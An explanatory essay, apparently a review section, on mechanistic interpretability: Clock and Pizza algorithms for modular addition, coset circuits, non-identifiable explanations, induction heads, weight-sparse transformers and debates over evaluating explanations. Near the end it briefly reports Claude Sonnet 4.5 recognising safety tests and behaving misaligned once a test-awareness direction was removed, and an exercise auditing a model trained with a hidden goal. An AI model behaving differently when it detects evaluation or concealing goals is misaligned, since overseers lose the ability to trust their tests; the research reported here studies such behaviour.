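
On a 12-hour dial, the pairs that add up to 6 include 3 + 3, 2 + 4, 1 + 5 and 9 + 9 (since 18 is 6 modulo 12). Their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. For pairs that add up to 8, the midpoints lie on the line through 4 and 10. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network can compute the answer from which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it falls in.

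As in the networks that Yip and colleagues studied, which also gave both numbers equal attention, averaging provides only half of the required angle, so the network has to double it. Absolute values are enough for that, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and two neurons can produce an absolute value: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The trained networks used a more complicated combination of the same kind. At a single frequency, the two algorithms give these logits:

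$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)\big|\,\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The Pizza's weakness is the extra factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour dial, 0 and 6 are opposite each other, as are 1 and 7, so both pairs have the centre as their midpoint even though their sums differ. Modulo 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still give a very weak signal. A Pizza network answered 32.8 per cent of questions correctly when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embedding, and 91.4 per cent when they kept three. A Clock network with three circles answered every question correctly.

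The Pizza network had three more circles, each paired with one of the main three and strongest where its partner was weakest. With all six, the network made no mistakes. The extra circles seem to have the same function as the double-frequency waves that Yip and colleagues found.

### Measures that separate them

Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the Pizza network and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula would explain roughly 80 per cent even in an ideal Pizza network, because the formulas differ only by a factor between 0 and 1. Someone who had considered only the Clock could easily have attributed the unexplained variance to noise.

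They therefore designed two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings:

$$s_g = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(a,b,c)\in S} \text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right).$$

Here *Q*_abc is the logit for answer *c* to the question *a* + *b*, *E*_a and *E*_b are the embeddings of *a* and *b*, *S* is a random sample of 100 cases, and sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect. In the Clock, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the gradients generally differ.

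Distance irrelevance measures whether the right answer's logit depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Let *L*_{i,j} be the right answer's logit on the question *i* + *j*. Then

$$q = \frac{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{d} \text{std}_i\,(L_{i,\,i+d})}{\text{std}_{i,j}\,(L_{i,j})},$$

where std is the standard deviation, *p* is the modulus, and the sum runs over every difference *d*. In an ideal Pizza, questions with the same difference have the same logit, so *q* is zero.

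| Network | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention (Pizza) | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary attention (Clock) | 33.36% | 0.85 |

The measures are better at identifying a Pizza than a Clock. An ideal Clock gives the right answer the same logit on every question, so its distance irrelevance would be undefined (zero divided by zero). This network's 0.85 therefore reflects the pattern of its imperfections. An ideal Clock's gradient symmetricity would be about zero, well below this network's 33 per cent. Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the main sign of a Pizza, and high gradient symmetricity as a reason to rule out a Clock.

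To move networks from one algorithm to the other, they mixed the two types of attention:

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J,$$

where *M* is the learned attention, *J* is constant attention, and α is the attention rate. At low rates the networks learned the Pizza, and above a fairly sharp threshold they learned the Clock. The threshold was higher in wider networks. Zhong and colleagues think this is because extra width makes the linear layers more capable while each attention weight remains a single number. Networks near the threshold may use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

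These results cover only networks with clearly circular embeddings. Under Zhong and colleagues' strict standard, 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met this condition, as did between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out how those networks add. Most of the networks in the study may therefore have used neither algorithm in its pure form.

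The running example is probably a Clock, because two of its attention heads multiply waves, which constant attention cannot do. Its logits are weaker evidence and would not be enough alone. The five-cosine formula explained 95 per cent of the logits' variance, more than a pure Pizza would allow, but the same kind of formula fitted Yip and colleagues' equal-attention networks even better because of the double-frequency waves.

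### One abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of a single algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The ordinary theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and of 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets have only 14 in common.

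This doesn't work modulo 113, because 113 is prime. But a wave can pick out a looser set. On the *k* = 14 wave, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours. A neuron whose wave peaks at 50 responds most strongly to 50, a little less to 42 and 58, less again to 34 and 66, and so on until the wave drops below zero. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Neurons at other frequencies pick out different sets, and the right answer gets the highest logit because it belongs to all of them.

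They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90 per cent chance that the right answer outscores every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. In experiments over a wide range of moduli, the number of frequencies the networks learned also grew roughly logarithmically.

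The other evidence comes from transformers of both types and networks without attention, with one to four layers. Nearly all first-layer neurons closely followed simple waves in *a* and *b*, and replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy at 100 per cent. Later transformer layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets.

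McCracken and colleagues unify the Clock and Pizza algorithms by leaving out the step on which they differ. They describe their algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, and they do not specify whether the network multiplies waves or takes absolute values. The difference still matters for predictions, because with a single circle a Pizza, unlike a Clock, fails on nearly opposite numbers.

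Finding approximate cosets also adds little to finding waves, because a neuron that follows a wave is automatically positive on a set of neighbouring points. Both earlier explanations already included waves. McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the exact theorem, and widened the idea when many of the learned frequencies didn't fit. They still don't know why networks with trainable embeddings or extra layers learn only a few frequencies, when simpler networks learn nearly all of them.

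### Matrices or cosets

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards also form a group, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as one of the 120. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to combine these shuffles, but they disagreed about how the network does it.

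Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, think the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. Such an assignment is called a representation, ρ. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(*ab*), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
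3. For each candidate answer *c*, multiply by the matrix that undoes *c* and add up the diagonal entries. The total is highest when *c* is the right answer.

For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, and the total is 2 cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The Clock is therefore a special case, which is a good reason to take the proposal seriously.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found that the neurons compare positions instead. Suppose a neuron helps to determine whether the combined shuffle moves the fifth card to first place. The first shuffle moves that card to some intermediate place, and the second moves some card to first place. The answer is yes only if these two places are the same. The neuron receives one number for each of them, chosen so that matching places cancel:

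| Intermediate place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value from the first shuffle | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Value from the second shuffle | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

A total of zero means yes and any other total means no, but ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. All the shuffles that move the fifth card to the same place form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call this a coset circuit. Other neurons use different cosets, such as the shuffles that swap an even number of pairs. Knowing where every card goes is enough to identify the shuffle.

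Chughtai and colleagues had strong evidence by the usual standards. Two representations, called sign and standard, explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits and almost everything in the embeddings. The researchers could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly by combining neurons. Removing the standard matrix from the neurons raised the loss from 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Replacing the neurons with the matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

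None of this rules out a coset circuit. For the standard representation, the total in step 3 always equals the number of cards that *ab* and *c* send to the same place, minus 1, so a network that counts matching positions produces the same pattern of logits as one that multiplies matrices. Recovering the matrix doesn't rule out a coset circuit either. If the neurons encode where each card goes, that information forms a 5 × 5 table of zeros and ones, which a change of coordinates turns into the standard matrix plus a constant. Ablating those directions would also ruin a coset circuit.

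Stander and colleagues make a similar argument in general form. They proved that values that depend only on certain cosets are concentrated on particular representations, so the coset explanation predicts finding those representations. They found no evidence that the network stores or multiplies the representation matrices, except for the sign representation, which is just +1 or −1.

They also found patterns that the matrix explanation does not predict. In 128 networks trained on shuffles of five cards and 100 trained on six, over 99 per cent of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most took almost exactly one value per coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-card networks. The output weights of neurons that used the same coset had an average correlation of 81 per cent, compared with about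 zero for neurons that used different cosets from the same family.

Their most informative test changed the network in a way that should help only if the coset explanation is right. They replaced every ReLU with an absolute value, so that a single neuron could detect any mismatch. The average loss fell from 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.69 × 10⁻¹³. This is stronger evidence than a lower loss after an edit usually is, because the coset explanation gave a specific reason to expect it. Reversing the signs of the values from both shuffles left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing only one set reduced it to zero.

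For shuffles, the evidence favours cosets. But Stander and colleagues studied only two groups, while Chughtai and colleagues studied seven, including addition modulo 113, where exact cosets don't help. McCracken and colleagues propose approximate cosets as the common structure for all groups. Their evidence comes only from modular addition and from Stander and colleagues' results on shuffles, and they describe the claim about other groups as a conjecture.

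In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues proposed a unified explanation of networks that learn group operations and used accuracy bounds to compare it with earlier explanations. This comparison is fairer than letting each team choose its own evidence, although a loose bound doesn't show that an explanation is wrong.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

The two disputes involve a few explanations that people happened to think of. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to list every explanation that would pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. They called a method non-identifiable if incompatible explanations pass its test equally well.

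Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers searched in two directions.

- **Starting from circuits.** They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR with no errors.
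- **Reading each circuit.** They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in all.
- **Starting from algorithms.** They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network where each one's internal variables could be. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

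Several interpretations can fit one neuron's activations perfectly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 0.4 when one is true and 1.1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is 0.2 and AND if it is 0.7.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. These counts leave out networks in which the search found nothing.

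The disagreement is somewhat smaller than the numbers suggest. A circuit with one unnecessary connection counts as a different circuit, and the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. Explanations of XOR can also pass the tests easily, because XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise Méloux and colleagues added. When they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell significantly, at least up to four gates. An explanation of the modulo-113 network has to get far more right, since there are 113 logits for each of 12,769 inputs.

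The problem can persist in bigger networks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. But later work on language models suggests that the number of circuits is a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

### Different networks and different circuits

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, separately trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of bits and track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 were always right. The researchers then swapped every possible set of hidden units between two inputs to find the smallest set that transferred the odd-or-even information with more than 90 per cent success. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

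Language models varied too. On the IOI task, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to pass the same threshold. Five models with the same architecture, trained alike except for their random seeds, needed two each.

These results describe how many components carry some information, not which algorithm the network runs. Two networks could use the same procedure, with one storing the result in two units and the other in three. The count also depends on the threshold. In one recurrent network it dropped from four to three during training because the best set of three crossed the 90 per cent threshold. At a threshold of 95 per cent, some of the five language models needed three heads and others still needed two.

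The same work provides a lower bound on how many experiments it takes to establish a claim about a mechanism:

$$\text{expected number of interventions} \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}.$$

Here α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. *D*\* measures the average information each intervention gives for distinguishing the real mechanism from the most similar one that would make the claim false. If both mechanisms produce the same results in the experiment, *D*\* is zero and no amount of data can distinguish them. He and colleagues constructed two systems with identical inputs and outputs but different internal connections. Behavioural tests could never tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

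Suppose someone claims that a set of heads succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error. If the true rate is 95 per cent, the bound is about 180 swaps. If it is 91 per cent, the bound is about 5,200. The common approach of testing candidate sets on a fixed batch of prompts is much less reliable. With 100 prompts, it accepted claims 38 per cent of the time when they were false by half a percentage point.

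The evidence needed also depends on the form of the claim. A researcher can show that two heads are enough by finding one pair that works, but showing that no single head is enough means ruling out every head, which took about 1,000 interventions per model. Doing the same for every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. A claim that an explanation is the only one requires ruling out the alternatives in this way, which is sometimes possible. In each of the five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds, a check of every pair found exactly one that passed the 90 per cent threshold.

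*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies the opposite case, in which one network yields many circuits. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task that requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. In each model, they ran the search three times for each of five token sets, four covering different ranges of frequency in the training data and one mixed control. The circuits for rare and common tokens had noticeably different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. This looked like evidence that the models handle rare tokens by a separate mechanism.

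Further tests didn't support that. Connections found with one range of tokens also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of their performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens showed that the internal representations were interchangeable. Even with the same range of tokens, repeated searches gave different circuits, so part of the variation came from the search itself.

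A negative result like this is convincing only if the tests could have found a difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers that used separate components for two rules, and the same tests detected the differences in both structure and function. The tests could still have missed very small effects, or differences between token positions or between features within a component.

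The two studies are compatible, since one compares separate networks and the other compares circuits within a network. But the Pythia results are a reason for caution about the variation that He and colleagues found. They measured circuit sizes exactly for the recurrent networks, so an unreliable search can't explain the differences there. Counting units still doesn't show whether a network with two such units computes the answer differently from a network with three.

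### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. If it correctly predicts what a network will do and how it will respond to changes, it may be useful even if another explanation does the same. They point to the dispute over interpretability illusions, where Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that it lets people predict and control a network's output.

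Leaving rival explanations unresolved is reasonable when the goal is clear and the rivals make the same predictions about it. Someone who wants to steer a network between two answers may not care which of two subspaces is the "real" one. But explanations that have made the same predictions on every test so far can still make different predictions on the next. The matrix and coset explanations both accounted for the shuffling network's logits, but only the coset explanation gave a reason to expect the improvement that came from absolute values.

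The alternative is to make the criteria stricter. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation, and it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different algorithm because it needs one more neuron. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria at once.

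Stricter criteria would probably eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations, though nobody has shown that they would leave only one. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a unique explanation may be unattainable. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different underlying quantities but predict the same result for every experiment. If two explanations of a network were equivalent in that way, no intervention could distinguish them, and choosing between them would have no practical consequences. The Clock and the Pizza are not equivalent, since keeping a single circle in the embedding is enough to tell them apart.

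## Whether success on small networks carries over to larger ones

Most of the successes described so far come from networks with one or two layers, each trained on a single task with a short correct procedure. Researchers chose such tasks partly because they expected to be able to explain the results. A high score may therefore result more from the choice of task than from the methods.

The methods also depend on how well defined the task is. Researchers would naturally look for waves in a network that adds modulo 113, but nobody can write down the correct procedure for continuing a conversation.

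In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team says that toy models, and even small language models such as GPT-2 small, are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". The team doesn't rule out such projects but holds them to a higher standard. One member, Neel Nanda, led the work on the modulo-113 network, so the objection comes partly from within small-model research.

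The team suspects that networks contain some clear structure, which produces the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. Researchers have explained some of the structure but very little of the tail. If that is right, tidy tasks such as addition may leave out the hardest part of the problem, because networks need few such heuristics to do them.

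ARC replies that anyone who hopes to fully understand a model with billions of parameters probably has to be able to understand one with a few hundred easily. If researchers can't do that, they at least learn how big the challenge is. The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, makes a similar case for toy models of the brain. Its example is an artificial network with a single hidden neuron. Silencing the network's parts one at a time gave a misleading picture of how it worked, so researchers developed a way to silence combinations of parts. They later applied the method to a model with 56 billion parameters.

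A counterexample from a small network is useful even if larger networks turn out to be different. In the three-neuron network, a swap opened a route that ordinary inputs never use. This is enough to show that perfect interchange intervention accuracy can be misleading, and inferring from it alone doesn't become valid when a network has billions more weights.

When a method merely fails to explain a particular small network, that is weaker evidence about larger ones. ARC's 432-parameter network may be hard to explain because it has only 16 neurons and seems to need all of them, and a wider network might have room to keep different jobs apart. Success doesn't automatically carry over either, so each finding has to be checked in larger models. *The pea the mouse and the LLM* accepts that some mechanisms appear only at scale, but defends small networks as a way to learn how understanding works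 at all.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are a mechanism that researchers worked out in a small transformer and then found in large ones. Given the text A B C A B, for example, the model should predict C. As Barez and colleagues explain, a head in an earlier layer writes information about each token into the next position, so the position of C also contains information about the B before it. At the second B, the induction head uses this information to attend to C and raise its logit.

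Olsson and colleagues, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), tracked this mechanism during training with two scores. The first measures how much the model benefits from earlier text:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}.$$

If the loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model makes better use of earlier tokens.

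The second, the prefix matching score, measures individual heads. The researcher gives the model random tokens with repetitions and records how strongly each head attends to the token that came right after the current token's earlier occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1. Because the tokens are random, a head can't use grammar or meaning to find the right one.

Induction heads form abruptly, at about the same time as in-context learning improves sharply. The prefix matching score therefore gives little advance warning of the improvement and isn't clearly a progress measure in the sense used so far. It has an advantage over restricted loss because researchers can compute it at any point in training without knowing anything about the finished network. However, they had to discover induction heads before they could use the score this way.

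To test whether the heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the attention mechanism so that a single layer could form an induction head, which normally takes two. Unlike ordinary one-layer models, those with this change went through the abrupt transition. Two-layer models with the change went through it earlier than ordinary ones. This evidence is more specific than what Nanda and colleagues got by removing weight decay, because the change was designed to affect induction heads, but it comes from very small models.

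The attention pattern of induction heads also appears in larger models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) measured the prefix matching score of all 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. About 3 per cent scored at least 0.3, and some scored as high as 0.98. InternLM2-20B also had heads with high scores.

The meaning of the prefix-matching score is less clear. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) used a training loss that excluded every token an induction head could have predicted. The abrupt transition disappeared, but prefix matching only weakened. In another experiment, the researchers took the output of an early layer partway through normal training and inserted it into the untrained model. That layer had heads that track the previous token, but neither it nor any earlier layer had strong prefix matching. The highest prefix-matching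 score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

A head can match prefixes slightly without being trained to, so a prefix-matching score of 0.12 is weak evidence of an induction head. A score of 0.98 is far too high to be explained this way. Even a high score is far from a full explanation of what a head does, since Redwood Research found the standard account of induction heads too simple even for a two-layer model. The basic mechanism carried over to large models, but researchers can't assume that the details did.

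### Training for small circuits

Another approach is to train language models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

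They measured the size of the circuits as follows:

1. Write 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
2. For each task, search for the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss. A node is a single neuron or one channel through which a component reads or writes. The usual target was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer.
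3. Replace all other nodes with their average activation over the whole training distribution.
4. Count the nonzero weights that connect the remaining nodes, and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

The researchers then compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicted code about equally well. They matched the models because a sparse model that had learned less might have smaller circuits for that reason alone. At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's.

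Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers count connections. Suppose a circuit keeps 10 neurons and the 20 channels they read from. A dense model has 200 weights between them, and all 200 count even if most hardly matter, while a sparse model might have only 15. The researchers note that removing individual connections would be better than removing whole nodes, and doing so might shrink the dense circuits considerably. The count is still meaningful, because the sparse model has to do the task with the few weights it has.

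The individual circuits are more persuasive. The circuit for closing a string, for example, has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type of the opening mark to the end of the string.

A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this account is right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and cause a mistake. When tested with nothing ablated, the sparse model made this mistake. Similarly capable dense models did too, so the explanation of the sparse model correctly predicted an error in models that were not trained to be interpretable.

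The researchers also trained some sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect, and they describe these results as preliminary.

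The objection about tidy tasks applies here too. The researchers wrote the 20 tasks by hand and chose three circuits to study closely because they looked simple. Each circuit took about a day of work. The one that tracks a variable's type was only partly interpretable.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) helps answer this by examining single weights rather than hand-picked circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models.

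With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes a model worse at predicting code. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and haven't managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

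One result suggests that making a network larger can make it easier to explain. When the researchers made a model wider but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted code better and its circuits got smaller. This supports the idea that some small networks are hard to explain because they are cramped. But the researchers acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, and their experiments don't rule that out.

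### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers who accept all these results can still disagree about what to do next. The DeepMind team, which had been trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, announced in December 2025 that it would focus on specific safety problems instead. It wants interpretability research to be judged by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

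Under this pragmatic approach, a researcher first chooses an important goal, such as detecting deception in future AI systems, and then finds a proxy for that goal, a task that can be measured on today's models. A proxy task is good if success on it would make the researcher more confident of progress towards the goal.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders shaped this view. A sparse autoencoder is trained to describe a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. For much of 2024, Google DeepMind researchers worked on making these descriptions more accurate, but they didn't know what to conclude when the error shrank without reaching zero. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers based on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but the classifiers mostly didn't.

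The DeepMind team's main example of success comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it was good at recognising them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model. The DeepMind team acknowledges that the direction could also have contained something that caused misalignment, but doesn't think it did.

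Gao defended full explanation a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he describes as his personal opinion. He compares mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal wrong assumptions that a programmer would never have thought to test. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works now.

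Gao measures progress by whether explanations pass increasingly strict tests. One kind of test is to replace a model's activations with values simulated from the written explanations and check whether the model still performs well. Another is to apply causal scrubbing, or something stronger, to a circuit. Gao says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. This creates an incentive problem, because a result that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one.

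As evidence of progress, he compares the IOI circuit, which has 26 whole attention heads, with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons in sparse models. He concedes that the comparison is awkward because his team trained new models to be interpretable, while Wang and colleagues studied an existing model.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that full understanding is probably unattainable because AI systems absorb so much detail from the world. To answer even one question about a system with certainty, the commenter argued, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere else in it. Yogesh criticizes the pragmatic approach in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objecting to the use of interpretability tools judged only by a downstream metric: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

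The two positions are closer than this suggests, because the DeepMind team accepts correct predictions as a proxy task, including adversarial examples designed from an explanation, such as the long lists that caused errors in OpenAI's models. The positions differ when a method is useful but its success isn't fully explained. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, subtracting a direction was useful even though nobody could say in detail how the model recognised tests, so success on a task can't measure how much someone has explained. A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that an explanation was worth the effort.

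### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long discussed what makes one explanation better than another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi apply their answers to neural networks. They first require a mechanistic explanation to be about the network itself, to refer to things that really exist inside it, to give a step-by-step causal account and to make predictions that could turn out wrong. They then list virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three the most important for choosing between explanations:

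- **Simplicity.** This could mean positing few entities, having a short description or having a short program that generates the explanation. The choice matters, because a lookup table with 12,769 entries could count as a single entity.
- **Fruitfulness.** A fruitful explanation succeeds on data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- **Being hard to vary.** Any small change to the explanation should make it worse.

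They define the last of these mathematically. If *x* is the data, *E* the explanation and *k* a measure of complexity, a hard-to-vary explanation is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E).$$

The rotation explanation does well under this formula because it requires balanced coefficients, while an explanation that relies on a flexible alignment map does badly. But the formula has the same weakness as surprise accounting, since the result can depend on the measure of complexity used.

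Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for the data together than one piece at a time:

$$\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and the explanation is that it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Under this explanation, each flip on its own has a 1/2 probability of landing heads, and so does the whole sequence of ten heads. If the flips were independent, the sequence would have a probability of 1/1,024. The explanation therefore gains 9 bits by accounting for how the flips are related.

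Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that circuit researchers take accuracy and testable predictions seriously but neglect connections and general laws. Researchers usually explain one circuit at a time, and a faithfulness score is no higher if the same components also explain another task. Induction heads are an exception, since models reuse them for many tasks. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits their discovery with practical improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers.

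The framework doesn't produce a single score, and its ratings of different methods rely on judgement. It also assumes that explanations with virtues such as simplicity are more likely to be true. That is plausible for a network that does addition, but less so for a language model if much of its performance comes from a long tail of heuristics, because the simplest explanation of such a model might be the one that leaves out the most.

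### Whether people can use the explanation

Barez and colleagues propose a more practical scheme for evaluating explanations, with five parts.

| Part | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | How well a method's importance scores match the effects of actual interventions |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified components account for |
| Stability | Whether the findings survive changes in random seed, settings and wording |
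| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour |
| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation |

Some of the names differ from earlier usage. Wang and colleagues' faithfulness, for instance, is closest to sufficiency, which comes under causal validity.

Specificity is hard to study in a network with one task. An intervention's specificity is its effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If ablating a circuit lowers the target score by 6 points and two other scores by 1 point each, specificity is 6/8, or 75 per cent. The modulo-113 network only adds, so it has no other behaviour to compare, and any intervention that affects its addition would score 100 per cent.

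Human interpretability is what the numerical scores in earlier sections leave out. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring it by how much an explanation helps people predict what a model will do:

$$P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

If people correctly predict 80 per cent of a model's answers with an explanation and 65 per cent without it, the explanation's utility is 15 percentage points. Researchers can also test whether an explanation helps people find and fix a model's errors, and whether different people interpret it the same way.

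The rotation explanation would score zero on the simplest version of the prediction test. The finished network is always right, so anyone who can add modulo 113 can predict its answers without knowing how it works. In a better test, people would predict what happens when someone removes a frequency or moves a single wave. The bracket-counting explanation would probably score well even on the simple version, because few people would otherwise expect a long list to cause a mistake.

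Such studies are expensive, and their results depend on who takes part, since an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may confuse others. Barez and colleagues also warn that researchers often show that an explanation is understandable without checking that it is faithful, which favors persuasive explanations over correct ones.

The DeepMind team describes an exercise with a known right answer, in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. This tests people's understanding more directly than a faithfulness score does, but the participants also had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents. The team points out that some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate search through those documents.
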